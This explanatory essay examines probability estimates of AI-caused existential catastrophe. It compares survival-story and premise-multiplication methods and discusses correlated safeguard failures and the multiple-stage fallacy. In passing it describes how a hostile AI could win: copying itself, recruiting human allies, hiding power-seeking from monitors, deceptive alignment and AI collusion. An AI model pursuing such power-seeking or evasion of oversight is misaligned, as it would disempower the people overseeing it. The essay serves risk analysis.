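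Bentham's Bulldog's figure of 60% is twice Robins's. Harms objects that it requires five things to go right. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, join together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 33%. For the chance of all five to reach 60%, each would need a chance of about 90%.

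Harms's calculation is useful, but the steps may make one another more likely. An attack that killed thousands of people would be hard to miss and would make governments more willing to cooperate, so 90% may be reasonable for some of the later steps. Bentham's Bulldog cites Chernobyl, saying that nuclear power was shut down afterward despite its low risks. As Harms replies, many reactors kept running and countries are still building new ones. Chernobyl shows that a disaster can turn some countries against a technology, but with AI, even one country that kept developing it might be enough for a catastrophe.

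### A hostile system could not win

Cappelen and colleagues do not list this safeguard separately, because they define extremely powerful AI as AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Bentham's Bulldog gives it 20%. He thinks an AI system might need to run experiments that it could not hide, and that there may be no cheap technology that could kill everyone. He also argues that John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest person who ever lived, could not have taken over the world, especially if he had been a mind in a computer with no body.

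Harms thinks the comparison understates what software can do. An AI system can copy itself, operate machines all over the world and work much faster than people. It could earn money and find human allies. By this stage of the argument, people have failed to catch or ban it, so it might not need to hide its experiments. It also wouldn't have to win a war, since people might hand over control because AI systems had outcompeted them economically or persuaded them to step aside.

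LeCun's argument for optimism is stronger than the one from von Neumann because he expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as clever as any AI that tries to manipulate them. He also thinks new discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. If the earlier safeguards failed because one developer made a mistake, everyone else's systems might defend humanity well, but if they failed because nobody knew how to align powerful AI, the defenders would have the same fault as the attacker. Grossi's point about AI overseers applies here too.

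Robins puts the chance that AI will not be a physical threat at just 1%, and the chance that a hostile superintelligence would spare humanity also at 1%. Both figures seem too low, since nobody knows how much a superintelligent system could achieve in the physical world against determined opposition. But raising one of them to 20% would lower his total only from 42% to about 36%.

### What changes Bentham's Bulldog's estimate

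Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the multiple-stage fallacy, which involves dividing an event into too many steps. He also objects more specifically that the two alignment stages use much of the same evidence, and he asks why they are separate. The second stage assumes that ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, yet Bentham's Bulldog again cites reinforcement learning and training in many different environments as reasons for optimism.

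The table shows how much this matters. The second row uses Harms's 33% for catching AI systems and shutting them down. The third row assumes that better alignment methods add nothing to the 70% chance that ordinary training works. This is more pessimistic than his suggestion to merge the two stages at 91%, which would leave the total unchanged.

| Change to the inputs | Chance that every safeguard fails |
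|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Near miss and shutdown at 33% | 4.4% |
| Alignment counted once, at 70% | 8.6% |
| Both changes | 14.5% |

The truth about alignment probably lies between the first and third rows, because some future methods may work for reasons that have nothing to do with today's training. Even so, a reader can accept most of what Bentham's Bulldog says and still get several times his figure. For example, *The basic case for doom*, another essay that multiplies rough probabilities, assigns 50%, 60%, 30% and 70% to four premises of an argument for catastrophe, which gives about 6%.

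Harms regards any figure below 5% as overconfident or uninformed if it assumes that people build superintelligence. On that assumption, Bentham's Bulldog's figure is 2.6% divided by 0.9, or 2.9%. This implies that he is about 97% confident that superintelligence would not lead to catastrophe through misalignment. He may have good reasons, but this is a bolder claim than any of his individual inputs, none of which is above 70%.

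The 2.6% also covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog separately estimates about an 8% chance of AI causing catastrophe in other ways, such as through people misusing it. If the two do not overlap, his total for existential catastrophe from AI is over 10%. Harms would add gradual disempowerment and the possibility that a single rogue system could hold humanity hostage even if nearly all the others were aligned.

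### Why Robins's estimate rose

Robins took his list of claims from Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk. Each claim is a reason to reject the argument for doom. Robins first published an estimate of 2.76% on 12 June 2025, and had revised it to 3.38% by 23 June. The page for Shapira's interview with Robins, *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, links to the revised version. Three of Robins's inputs changed between that version and the August 2026 version. The last column shows how much each change would have changed his total on its own.

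| Claim | 2025 | 2026 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is not coming soon | 15% | 5% | up 4.4 points |
| Intelligence brings moral goodness | 30% | 15% | up 4.4 points |
| People would identify and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 30% | down 3.5 points |

He left the other inputs alone. He still gives a 25% chance that AI will not try to conquer the universe, and a 20% chance that researchers can solve alignment for superintelligence. If they do solve it, he gives an 80% chance that things will go well. Three other claims get 1% each. His published total matches this calculation:

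0.95 × (0.49 × 0.2 + 0.51 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 42.2%

The 0.95 is the chance that AGI arrives by 2040. The 0.51 is the chance that AI is then hostile, because it is not morally good, wants to expand and has not been aligned (0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8). The rest of the product containing 0.51 is the chance that AI is capable enough to be a threat, that nobody stops it and that it does not spare humanity. The first product inside the brackets multiplies the 49% chance that AI is not hostile by a 20% chance that things end badly anyway. These cases contribute about 9 of the 42 percentage points, so Robins's total would be substantial even if he were much more optimistic about hostile AI.

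The three changes raised this total by less than 5 points, from about 37.5% to 42.2%. His final estimate rose much more, from 3.38% to 17.42%, because he changed how he adjusts the total for other people's opinions. In 2025 he had used Bayes factors to reduce the total to about a tenth of its value. His reasons were that earlier predictions of doom had all been wrong, superforecasters thought the risk was low, and AI developers and officials did not seem worried.

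In 2026 he dropped the adjustments for past predictions and for the calm of developers and officials. He now thinks past prophets of doom are a poor comparison, because today's warnings come from leading experts in the field, and because nobody would be alive to record a prediction of extinction that had come true. He also says it was naive to assume that insiders would stop if they saw a serious danger, and many of them have since spoken about it openly. He still gives a weight of 60% to superforecasters, whose median was 0.88%:

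0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

His 2025 inputs would have given about 15.6% with the new weights, and his 2026 inputs would have given only 3.8% with the old adjustments. Robins says that most of the rise comes from this change and that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given about 9.1%. The superforecasters were also answering a different question, about the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their figure leaves out futures in which people lose control but survive, which Robins's broader idea of doom may include.

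His experience is a warning for anyone deriving a lower bound from a list of inputs. He had considered every claim on the list in 2025 and reached a total of 37.5%, but his published figure was under 4%.

### The range that remains for each assumption

The ranges below are judgements about the next few decades. Each gives the chance that an assumption holds if the ones above it have failed. The top of each range is the highest chance an optimist can defend with the evidence available at the end of 2026.

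| Assumption | Low | High | What limits the optimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stops short of dangerous capability | 5% | 30% | Progress continues, and a plateau would have to begin close to present abilities |
| Humanity halts development | 5% | 30% | Companies have paused for weeks, and most current proposals would regulate AI without stopping it |
| AI systems turn out well-disposed | 10% | 90% | Arguments for catastrophic power-seeking have gaps, but recent systems have done things they admit are wrong |
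| People catch dangerous systems and shut them down | 15% | 60% | Warnings have come early, but monitoring has had serious weaknesses |
| A hostile system could not win | 1% | 20% | The defenders' AI may share the attacker's faults |

Alignment has by far the widest range, because the evidence comes from systems much weaker than the ones in question. It is also the only assumption for which the strong optimist's 90% seems defensible. Taking the high figure in every row gives a probability of catastrophe of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 1.6%. Lowering the alignment figure to 80% raises the result to 3.1%, and lowering it to 70% raises the result to 4.7%.

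## When does multiplying steps give a lower bound, and when an upper bound?

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps gives a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe if the steps together would cause it, because catastrophe could also happen in another way. The product is an upper bound if catastrophe requires every step, because all the steps could happen and humanity could still survive. It equals the risk only when both conditions hold.

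Writers on AI use both kinds of product. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps on a route to catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues multiply the probabilities that different ways of surviving fail.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* considers AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they could do with more power. In April 2021, Carlsmith gave the following credences, each assuming the earlier premises are true.

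| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
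| This power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two figures of 40% lower the total most. Carlsmith thinks training systems hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before deployment. He also sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human power. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising both 40% figures to 56% would have roughly doubled the total.

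Carlsmith calls estimates based on these premises lower bounds because catastrophe can happen even if some of the premises are false. A company might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy. Somebody might build one out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. A system that lacked one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His figure also excludes the use of obedient AI for terrible ends, so the total risk from AI must be higher still.

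These arguments concern missing routes and don't account for mistakes in the six credences, which Carlsmith acknowledges are unstable. When he put low and high values into every premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. If the low values are right, the risk could be 2%, and his 5% would not be a lower bound.

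### Soares's estimate of 77%

Carlsmith's appendix compresses the argument into three premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) gives his own probabilities for them.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
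| Deployed systems disempower humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% |
| **All three** | **4.6%** | **76.7%** |

Soares and Carlsmith estimate the probability of the same route to catastrophe, so missing routes don't explain why Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their forecasts of when the systems will arrive account for a factor of only 1.3, their views on the difficulty of alignment for 2.7, and their views on what happens after deployment for almost 5. Soares also estimated the six-premise version, at about 69%. He considers both of his totals too low, partly because some catastrophes would not satisfy every premise.

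Carlsmith doubts that his product leaves out much of the risk. In his replies to Soares, he says that basically any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI involves enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and that the main stories also involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. He can imagine exceptions, such as a world where alignment is easy and people fail anyway, but he does not think they make up anything close to half of the risk. If he is right, the full risk from power-seeking is less than twice his product. His six premises would then be nearly necessary for such a catastrophe as well as sufficient, and the lower bound would also be a rough estimate of the full risk.

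Soares objects to more than a few missing routes, because he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. There must be enough time and a workable plan, researchers must solve the technical problem, and the organisations that build the technology must use it well. A failure in any of these could be enough for disaster, which is why people call his view disjunctive. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

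To show Carlsmith what such an argument looks like, Soares made up an example. Suppose that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare (50%), alignment is fairly easy (75%) and researchers work on alignment seriously and competently (60%). The chance of all three is 22.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is at least 77.5%. It could be higher because humanity could have all three advantages and still fail.

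This lower bound assumes that humanity can survive only if it has all three advantages. Carlsmith replies that humanity would surely have some chance with less than twenty years, and that a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Suppose humanity always survives when it has all three advantages, and survives a fifth of the time when it lacks one or more. Its chance of survival is then 22.5% + 0.2 × 77.5%, or 38%, and the risk of catastrophe is 62%. This small change in what survival requires puts the risk more than 15 percentage points below the supposed lower bound. An optimist can undermine the lower bound in any argument of this form by showing that one of the requirements is helpful but not necessary.

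### Bounding the risk from both sides

Dung thinks Cappelen and colleagues may have missed a survival story. He imagines a future with many AI systems, all more capable than people and many hostile to human goals. None can take over, because the others would stop it. Humanity survives even though research has not stalled, the systems are not aligned, and people do not control them. He compares this with why no one has yet destroyed humanity. Nobody has the power to do it alone, and large groups of would-be destroyers find it hard to cooperate.

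Cappelen and colleagues count futures like this as a form of oversight, which Dung finds strained because no human is overseeing anything. How likely the story is matters more, and Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt it. Copies of one system might coordinate much better than groups of people do, and systems with different goals might still cooperate against humanity. A balance of power among AI systems also need not leave any power for people. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human or institution rules the world. The story deserves some probability, but probably not enough to change the estimate much.

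Dung's general point doesn't depend on his example. The survival-story method overestimates the probability of catastrophe if it misses a way to survive, while an estimate like Carlsmith's is too low if it misses a way to be destroyed. He recommends using both methods for this reason. One can add the probabilities of several destruction stories, as long as cases where more than one happens are counted only once.

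Overlap between routes has a limited effect on the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe, which always lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all. Bentham's Bulldog gives 2.6% for misaligned AI and 8% for other routes, so his total is 10.6% if the two never overlap and 8% if the misalignment cases all fall within the others.

Dung also proposes checking whether a person's lower bound is above her upper bound, in which case at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's six credences and also gives each of the four survival stories a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones fail. Her lower bound on the probability of catastrophe is 5.1% by 2070, and her upper bound is 0.01% over a few thousand years. She cannot keep both, because a lower bound for 2070 also holds for later dates. The two definitions of catastrophe differ slightly,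 but hardly enough to explain a 500-fold gap.

She can't tell from the test which list to correct. She might have been too confident in the survival stories, or too ready to accept "40%" for a premise she had never thought about. The test also works only within one person's beliefs, because if Carlsmith's lower bound exceeds somebody else's upper bound, they just disagree.

An upper bound from survival stories can fail even when the list is complete, because some stories may not guarantee survival. Robins, for example, gives a 20% chance that things end badly even if AI is not hostile. Suppose the moderate optimist is right that all four stories fail with probability 6.25%, but if at least one succeeds, there is still a 5% chance of catastrophe by some other means. Her risk is then 6.25% + 0.05 × 93.75%, or about 10.9%, well above the supposed upper bound of 6.25%.

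### Can a catch-all story complete the list?

Adding "humanity survives in some other way" makes any list of survival stories complete. Dung argues that this does not help, because nobody can estimate the probability of a story without some concrete idea of what happens in it. He adds that a logically complete list can still mislead. Someone who includes oversight but never thinks about rival AI systems keeping one another in check may set the probability of oversight too low, even if the definition of oversight covers that case.

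His second point is better, because the probability a person writes down reflects the cases she thought of, even if the definition includes others. But his first point goes too far. People can roughly estimate how often similar lists have left out what eventually happened, and even a poor estimate shows how much the missing cases could matter.

The catch-all story lowers the moderate optimist's estimate only moderately. If she gives it a 20% chance of saving humanity after the other four have failed, her estimate falls from 6.25% to 5%. At 50% it falls to 3.1%. To get down to 1%, she would have to be 84% confident that something she cannot describe will save humanity after the other four stories have failed. An optimist may have a general faith in human resourcefulness, but at that level it would lower her estimate more than any of her arguments does.

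A catch-all story about destruction can make a small estimate many times larger. Suppose the strong optimist, with her 0.01%, admits a 1% chance that AI destroys humanity by a route that her safeguards do not cover. Her total rises to about 1%, a hundred times what it was. An unlisted way to survive, by contrast, only reduces an estimate in proportion. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that blocking one pathway is not enough to establish anything about overall risk. They want an analyst to look first for alternative routes and for weaknesses that several routes share.

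### What separate probabilities can establish

Shared weaknesses raise a second problem, even when the list is perfect. Suppose that each of four safeguards has a 10% marginal probability of failing, meaning its probability of failing when nothing is known about the other three. How likely is it that all four fail?

The marginal probabilities alone do not settle this. They only limit the answer to a range, known as the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If n events have marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

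max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n happen) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper end holds because a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts. For the lower end, an event with probability p has a 1 − p chance of not happening. The chance that at least one of the events does not happen is at most the sum of these chances, so the probability that they all happen is at least 1 minus that sum.

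| Each safeguard's chance of failing | Lowest chance that all four fail | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 65.61% | 90% |

In the last row, each safeguard works in ten of a hundred equally likely futures. If no two safeguards ever work in the same future, one of them saves humanity in forty futures and all four fail in the other sixty. If they all work in the same ten futures, all four fail in ninety. In the middle row, each safeguard works in fifty futures. Two of them might work in opposite halves, so that one always works when the other fails. Or all four might work in the same fifty, so that having four is no better than having one.

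This is a problem for anyone who wants to get a lower bound from optimistic assumptions. With four safeguards, the lower end of the range is above zero only if the four chances of failure add up to more than 300%, an average of more than 75% each. An optimist won't accept chances that high, so her four marginal probabilities will be compatible with zero risk, however carefully she chooses them. To get a lower bound above zero, she has to add a claim about how the failures are related.

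The product of the marginal probabilities is a lower bound on the chance that all four safeguards fail if, at each step, the earlier failures do not make the next one less likely. Each conditional probability is then at least as high as the marginal one. The moderate optimist could therefore defend 6.25% as a lower bound even if 50% were only her marginal figure for each safeguard.

Carlsmith and Cappelen and colleagues avoid this problem by using conditional probabilities, which already account for the dependence between steps. The product of these probabilities is exactly the probability that everything on the list happens. But people asked for a conditional probability easily give a marginal one instead, and then the true probability could again be anywhere in the Fréchet range.

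### One cause behind several failures

An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that we live in a hard world, where AI is so difficult to control that each safeguard fails 55% of the time. Otherwise, each safeguard fails 5% of the time. Within each kind of world, the failures are independent.

The marginal chance that any one safeguard fails is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05, or exactly 10%. Someone who treated the four safeguards as independent would therefore calculate a 0.01% chance that all of them fail. The correct answer is:

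0.1 × 0.55⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.92%

This is about 92 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the hard world. In the easier world, the chance of four failures together is only about one in 160,000.

The first safeguard fails 10% of the time. Its failure raises the probability that the world is hard from 10% to 55%, so the second safeguard then fails 32.5% of the time. The third fails 51.5% of the time when the first two have failed, and the fourth fails 54.7% of the time when the first three have. An estimate of 10% is correct for each safeguard on its own, but it is much too low for the last three once the earlier ones have failed, which is the only case where they matter.

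The result also depends on how bad the hard world is. Suppose it has only a 5% chance of being real, but each safeguard fails 80% of the time there and about 6.3% of the time otherwise. Each safeguard still has a 10% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all four fail is now about 2%. Nobody could distinguish this case from the previous one using only the marginal probabilities, because they are the same in both.

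The example suggests a better way to look for a lower bound. An optimist can estimate the chance that the world is hard and the chance that all four safeguards would fail if it were, instead of estimating each safeguard separately. Multiplying these gives a lower bound on the chance that all four fail, whatever happens in easier worlds. For example, a 10% chance of a hard world and a 30% chance that everything fails in it would give at least 3%. She still has to defend both numbers, but she no longer needs to estimate a long chain of conditional probabilities. Carlsmith recommends something similar in his replies to Soares. If one underlying factor connects several premises, he says, a good argument should make that factor its own premise and also allow for cases in which it is absent.

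Carlsmith's candidates for the underlying factor include very rapid progress in AI and general incompetence in society's response. Either could defeat several safeguards at once. Fast progress, for example, would leave less time for alignment research, monitoring and negotiating a ban. He also suggests a different kind of link: Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. The difficulty of alignment has no obvious causal connection with when powerful AI arrives, but if a theorist's unusual picture proves correct on one of these questions, that is a reason to trust it on the other. Estimates of the failures' probabilities may therefore need to treat them as dependent even when none causes another.

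Dependence also limits how low a pessimist can put the chance of survival. Soares accepts that the things he thinks must go right are correlated, because a society able to solve one problem would probably be able to solve the others. He says that however many problems he lists, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. Multiplying fifty marginal probabilities of success would give a figure near zero that is as misleading as the optimist's 0.01%.

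### When one failure helps the other safeguards

Shared causes make the product of marginal probabilities too low. The product can also be too high, if the failure of one safeguard makes the others work better. Suppose that each of four safeguards fails 10% of the time overall, but that each of the last three fails only 5% of the time once the earlier ones have failed, because people are now alarmed. The chance that all four fail is then 0.1 × 0.05³, or 0.00125%. Multiplying the overall failure rates gives 0.01%, which is eight times as high and therefore an upper bound in this case.

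Carlsmith thinks something like this could happen. He imagines an AI system that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before an extreme effort brings it under control. He expects that this would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation, and that some countries might threaten to bomb others that built large computing clusters. In that case, failed alignment would have made a ban much more likely.

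Soares agrees that this disaster might change minds, but he doubts that it will happen. A system would have to be capable enough to cause such damage but not quite capable enough to disempower humanity completely, and he thinks that range is narrow. He also points to the coronavirus pandemic, which he describes as a warning that cost ten trillion dollars. He predicted that countries would still not stop dangerous research on making viruses more infectious. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling and said he had been thinking about revising his fifth premise to reflect a stronger link between a trillion dollars of damage and total disempowerment.

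Another reason not to count heavily on alarm is that warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable. Carlsmith expects this whether or not the systems become safer, because they will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect. If so, the capability that defeats alignment training also removes the evidence that would have led to a ban. Alignment training and the ban would then fail together in the most dangerous cases, even if one helps the other in milder cases.

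A safety measure can also reduce one risk while increasing another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a trade-off between controlling AI and distributing it. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies makes sense for some dangers, but it makes a dangerous concentration of power more likely. An optimist who lowers her estimate of the risk of misuse because she expects tight restrictions should therefore consider raising her estimate of the risk of a takeover by the people who hold the models.

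The failures probably go together more often than they offset one another. Rapid progress, careless developers and a very hard technical problem would each weaken several safeguards, while alarm would help only after a disaster that is frightening, visible and survivable. This favours treating the product of marginal probabilities as a lower bound, but that is a judgement about the world, since mathematically the product could be either a lower or an upper bound.

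### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection, because no single technique is reliable enough. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine whether those layers would fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but still 10% if the techniques always fail together. In that case, a single technique with a 1% chance of failing would be ten times less likely to fail than all ten combined.

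They then compare seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. One is deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share human goals until it can safely stop pretending. Others include a sudden jump in capability, collusion between AI systems, and dangerous behaviour in situations unlike those in training.

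Three of the techniques fit easily into how developers already train their models: RLHF, a version of it that replaces the human raters with an AI model that follows written principles, and a technique in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. According to Dung and Mai, five of the seven failure modes apply to all three. The techniques share a training process, and they all work only if judging an answer is easier than producing one. If that stops being true for very capable systems, all three become unreliable together.

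Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive system but could fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It might miss a system that learned to deceive early in training, but it does not depend on a human judge or on rival systems staying honest. Together the two cover six of the seven failure modes. The exception is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. This problem affects every technique in the comparison except "Scientist AI", a proposal for systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own.

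The proposals with the fewest shared weaknesses tend to sacrifice capability. Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it. Dung and Mai also favour iterated amplification, in which people break a hard task into easier parts for AI systems to solve. Their case for it is less clear, because they mark it as not prone to deception or collusion in their summary table but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

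Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory. They did not measure how often the techniques fail together, and two techniques that share a failure mode do not necessarily fail at the same time. They also left out monitoring and government controls, which may fail for different reasons. Their analysis makes independence a poor starting assumption for the techniques in use today, but it does not provide a number to use in a calculation.

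An extra safeguard's value depends on whether it fails under the same conditions as existing ones, as well as on how often it fails. Suppose a developer already has a technique that fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, always under the same conditions, leaves the risk at 10%. Adding one that fails 40% of the time for unrelated reasons reduces the risk to 4%. Bentham's Bulldog's 70% estimate for better alignment methods is therefore easier to defend if those methods resemble debate combined with representation engineering than if they are improved versions of RLHF.

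## Does breaking the question into steps bias the answer?

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid mathematics, but people may be bad at estimating them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who list many stages on the way to an outcome, give each a probability and multiply them tend to get a result that is too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. If he is right, an estimate like Carlsmith's could be too low because it breaks the question into steps.

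### Why many steps may give a low answer

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

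*Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives several explanations for errors like this. The main one is that people update too little when they assume the earlier stages have happened. To estimate Trump's chances at the fifth stage, Silver had to assume that Trump had already won the first four, in which case Silver's 2015 picture of Republican voters was probably wrong. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who understand this change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

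People also avoid very high probabilities. The market's 75% meant roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the party convention. Without a market behind it, 90% might have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who knew the research on overconfidence. This reluctance matters more as the number of steps grows. If an event with a 90% chance of happening is divided into 24 equally likely steps, each step must have a conditional probability of 99.6%. Someone who instead writes 95% for each, which already sounds confident, gets a total of 29%.

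A list of stages can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. Finally, a sceptic who wants a low answer has a reason to keep adding stages.

Silver's forecast is weaker evidence of bias from breaking a question into steps than it first appears. If he had used the market's 75% for the last two stages together, his estimate would have risen only from 1.6% to 4.7%. Any larger mistake must have been in the first four stages. An unlikely outcome also doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong, and Arbital accepts that a low probability may have been reasonable in advance. Yudkowsky still concludes that stepwise estimation is "a doomed methodology", but one primary election is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

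### Do Carlsmith's reviewers show the problem?

*Multiple stages of fallacy*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, looks for the same error in estimates of AI risk. It uses the credences that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave for his premises. For each pair of premises, it calculates how the credences correlated across reviewers, and it finds more positive correlations than would be expected by chance.

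For example, reviewers who thought alignment would be hard also tended to think that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity. A general belief that AI will improve in sudden jumps could explain both answers. Reviewers who expected strong incentives to build the systems were also more likely to expect people to deploy them dangerously, perhaps because they think society is bad at resisting incentives.

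The author says readers should put almost no trust in this result. The analysis leaves out one reviewer and spreads Soares's answers to a shorter version of the argument across several premises. The significance test also wrongly treats the correlations as independent. The author is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct, and has not seen good evidence that stepwise estimates are too low in practice.

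Even a reliable correlation would show only that reviewers' opinions are related. This matters to an estimator who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Suppose she thinks the pessimist and the strong optimist from the four-story table are equally likely to be right. The pessimist gives each survival story a 90% chance of failing and the strong optimist gives it 10%, so her average for each story is 50%. Multiplying the four averages gives 6.25%, the moderate optimist's figure. But averaging the two reviewers' totals, 65.61% and 0.01%, gives 32.8%.

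The second calculation is correct, for the same reason as in the example of the hard world. The first failure is evidence that the pessimist was right, so it should raise her probability that the next story fails from 50% to 82%. The LessWrong post compares this to a trader who loses money on three different companies on three successive days. On the fourth day he should hesitate to bet against the market, even though he has learned nothing new about the fourth company.

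### The case for multiplying anyway

Yudkowsky also criticised a blogger's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. The blogger, jefftk (2016), defends the estimate in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He says he made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he gave little weight to the worry that simulating a revived brain would be too expensive, because computers would probably be cheap if the earlier steps had succeeded. He also knew of no likely alternative route to revival. He says he wasn't looking for an excuse to reject cryonics, and that before calculating he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

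He concedes some of the criticism. His first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing. He also agrees that it is hard to take into account that several surprising things have happened, so he takes such predictions less seriously.

His general defence is that people estimate badly when they have only a large, vague question to go on. Listing the steps makes them consider what has to happen, which helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. Similarly, someone who pictures one vivid AI takeover may not notice that it requires several separate failures. A long list of steps can exaggerate how many separate conditions a catastrophe requires, but a single overall guess can overlook some of them.

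jefftk points out that businesses routinely multiply steps to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and that this works better than guessing the final rate. However, a business can measure each rate among people who have completed the earlier steps, so its figures are automatically conditional. Nobody can observe a thousand worlds in which alignment failed and count how often oversight then worked. The example supports multiplication when there are data for each step, and only weakly supports it for AI.

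*Multiple stages of fallacy* also describes multiplication as the default method even for very good forecasters. Like Carlsmith, its author thinks his premises leave out little of the risk, mainly the chance that humanity loses control to a large network of individually aligned AI systems. This leaves poor conditional estimates as the more serious problem, which an estimator can try to correct.

### How the division creates a floor

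In a survival-story model, the same reluctance to give extreme figures can make the estimated risk too high. If someone never gives any of n stories more than a probability c of succeeding, her probability of catastrophe cannot be lower than:

(1 − c)ⁿ

The table shows how much this floor changes with the number of stories.

| Highest confidence in any story | One story | Two stories | Four stories | Eight stories |
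|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 4% | 0.16% | 0.0003% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |

Cappelen and colleagues could have listed two stories instead of four. In the first, which combines their two plateaus, nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI. In the second, humanity survives such AI through alignment or oversight. For a person who never gives any story a probability above 90%, using two stories would raise the lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from 0.01% to 1%.

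A consistent person's estimate would stay the same. The strong optimist's two figures of 90% for the plateaus already commit her to 99% for the combined story. If 99% seems absurd to her, she should reconsider both 90% figures. Dividing a story further has the opposite effect, because a bold claim can seem modest when split into parts. A reader might accept both of Bentham's Bulldog's figures of 70% for alignment and still object to the 91% they imply. Whether 90% is too high for a story therefore depends on how much the story covers.

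The effect is clearest for a person who answers 50% whenever she doesn't know. The table gives her probability of catastrophe for several of the lists already described.

| What she estimates | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six premises | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| The four survival stories | 0.5⁴ | 6.25% |
| The same stories combined into two | 0.5² | 25% |
| Soares's three requirements for survival | 1 − 0.5³ | 87.5% |

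Her answer ranges from under 2% to almost 90%, even though she knows equally little in every row. The lists cover slightly different outcomes and periods, but she is not responding to those differences.

### What makes one division better than another

There is no correct number of steps. Dividing a question helps when people can estimate the parts better than the whole, for instance because there is separate evidence about each part. Forecasters can study how fast companies have built chip factories in the past, but they have very little evidence for estimating the chance that "humanity survives in some other way".

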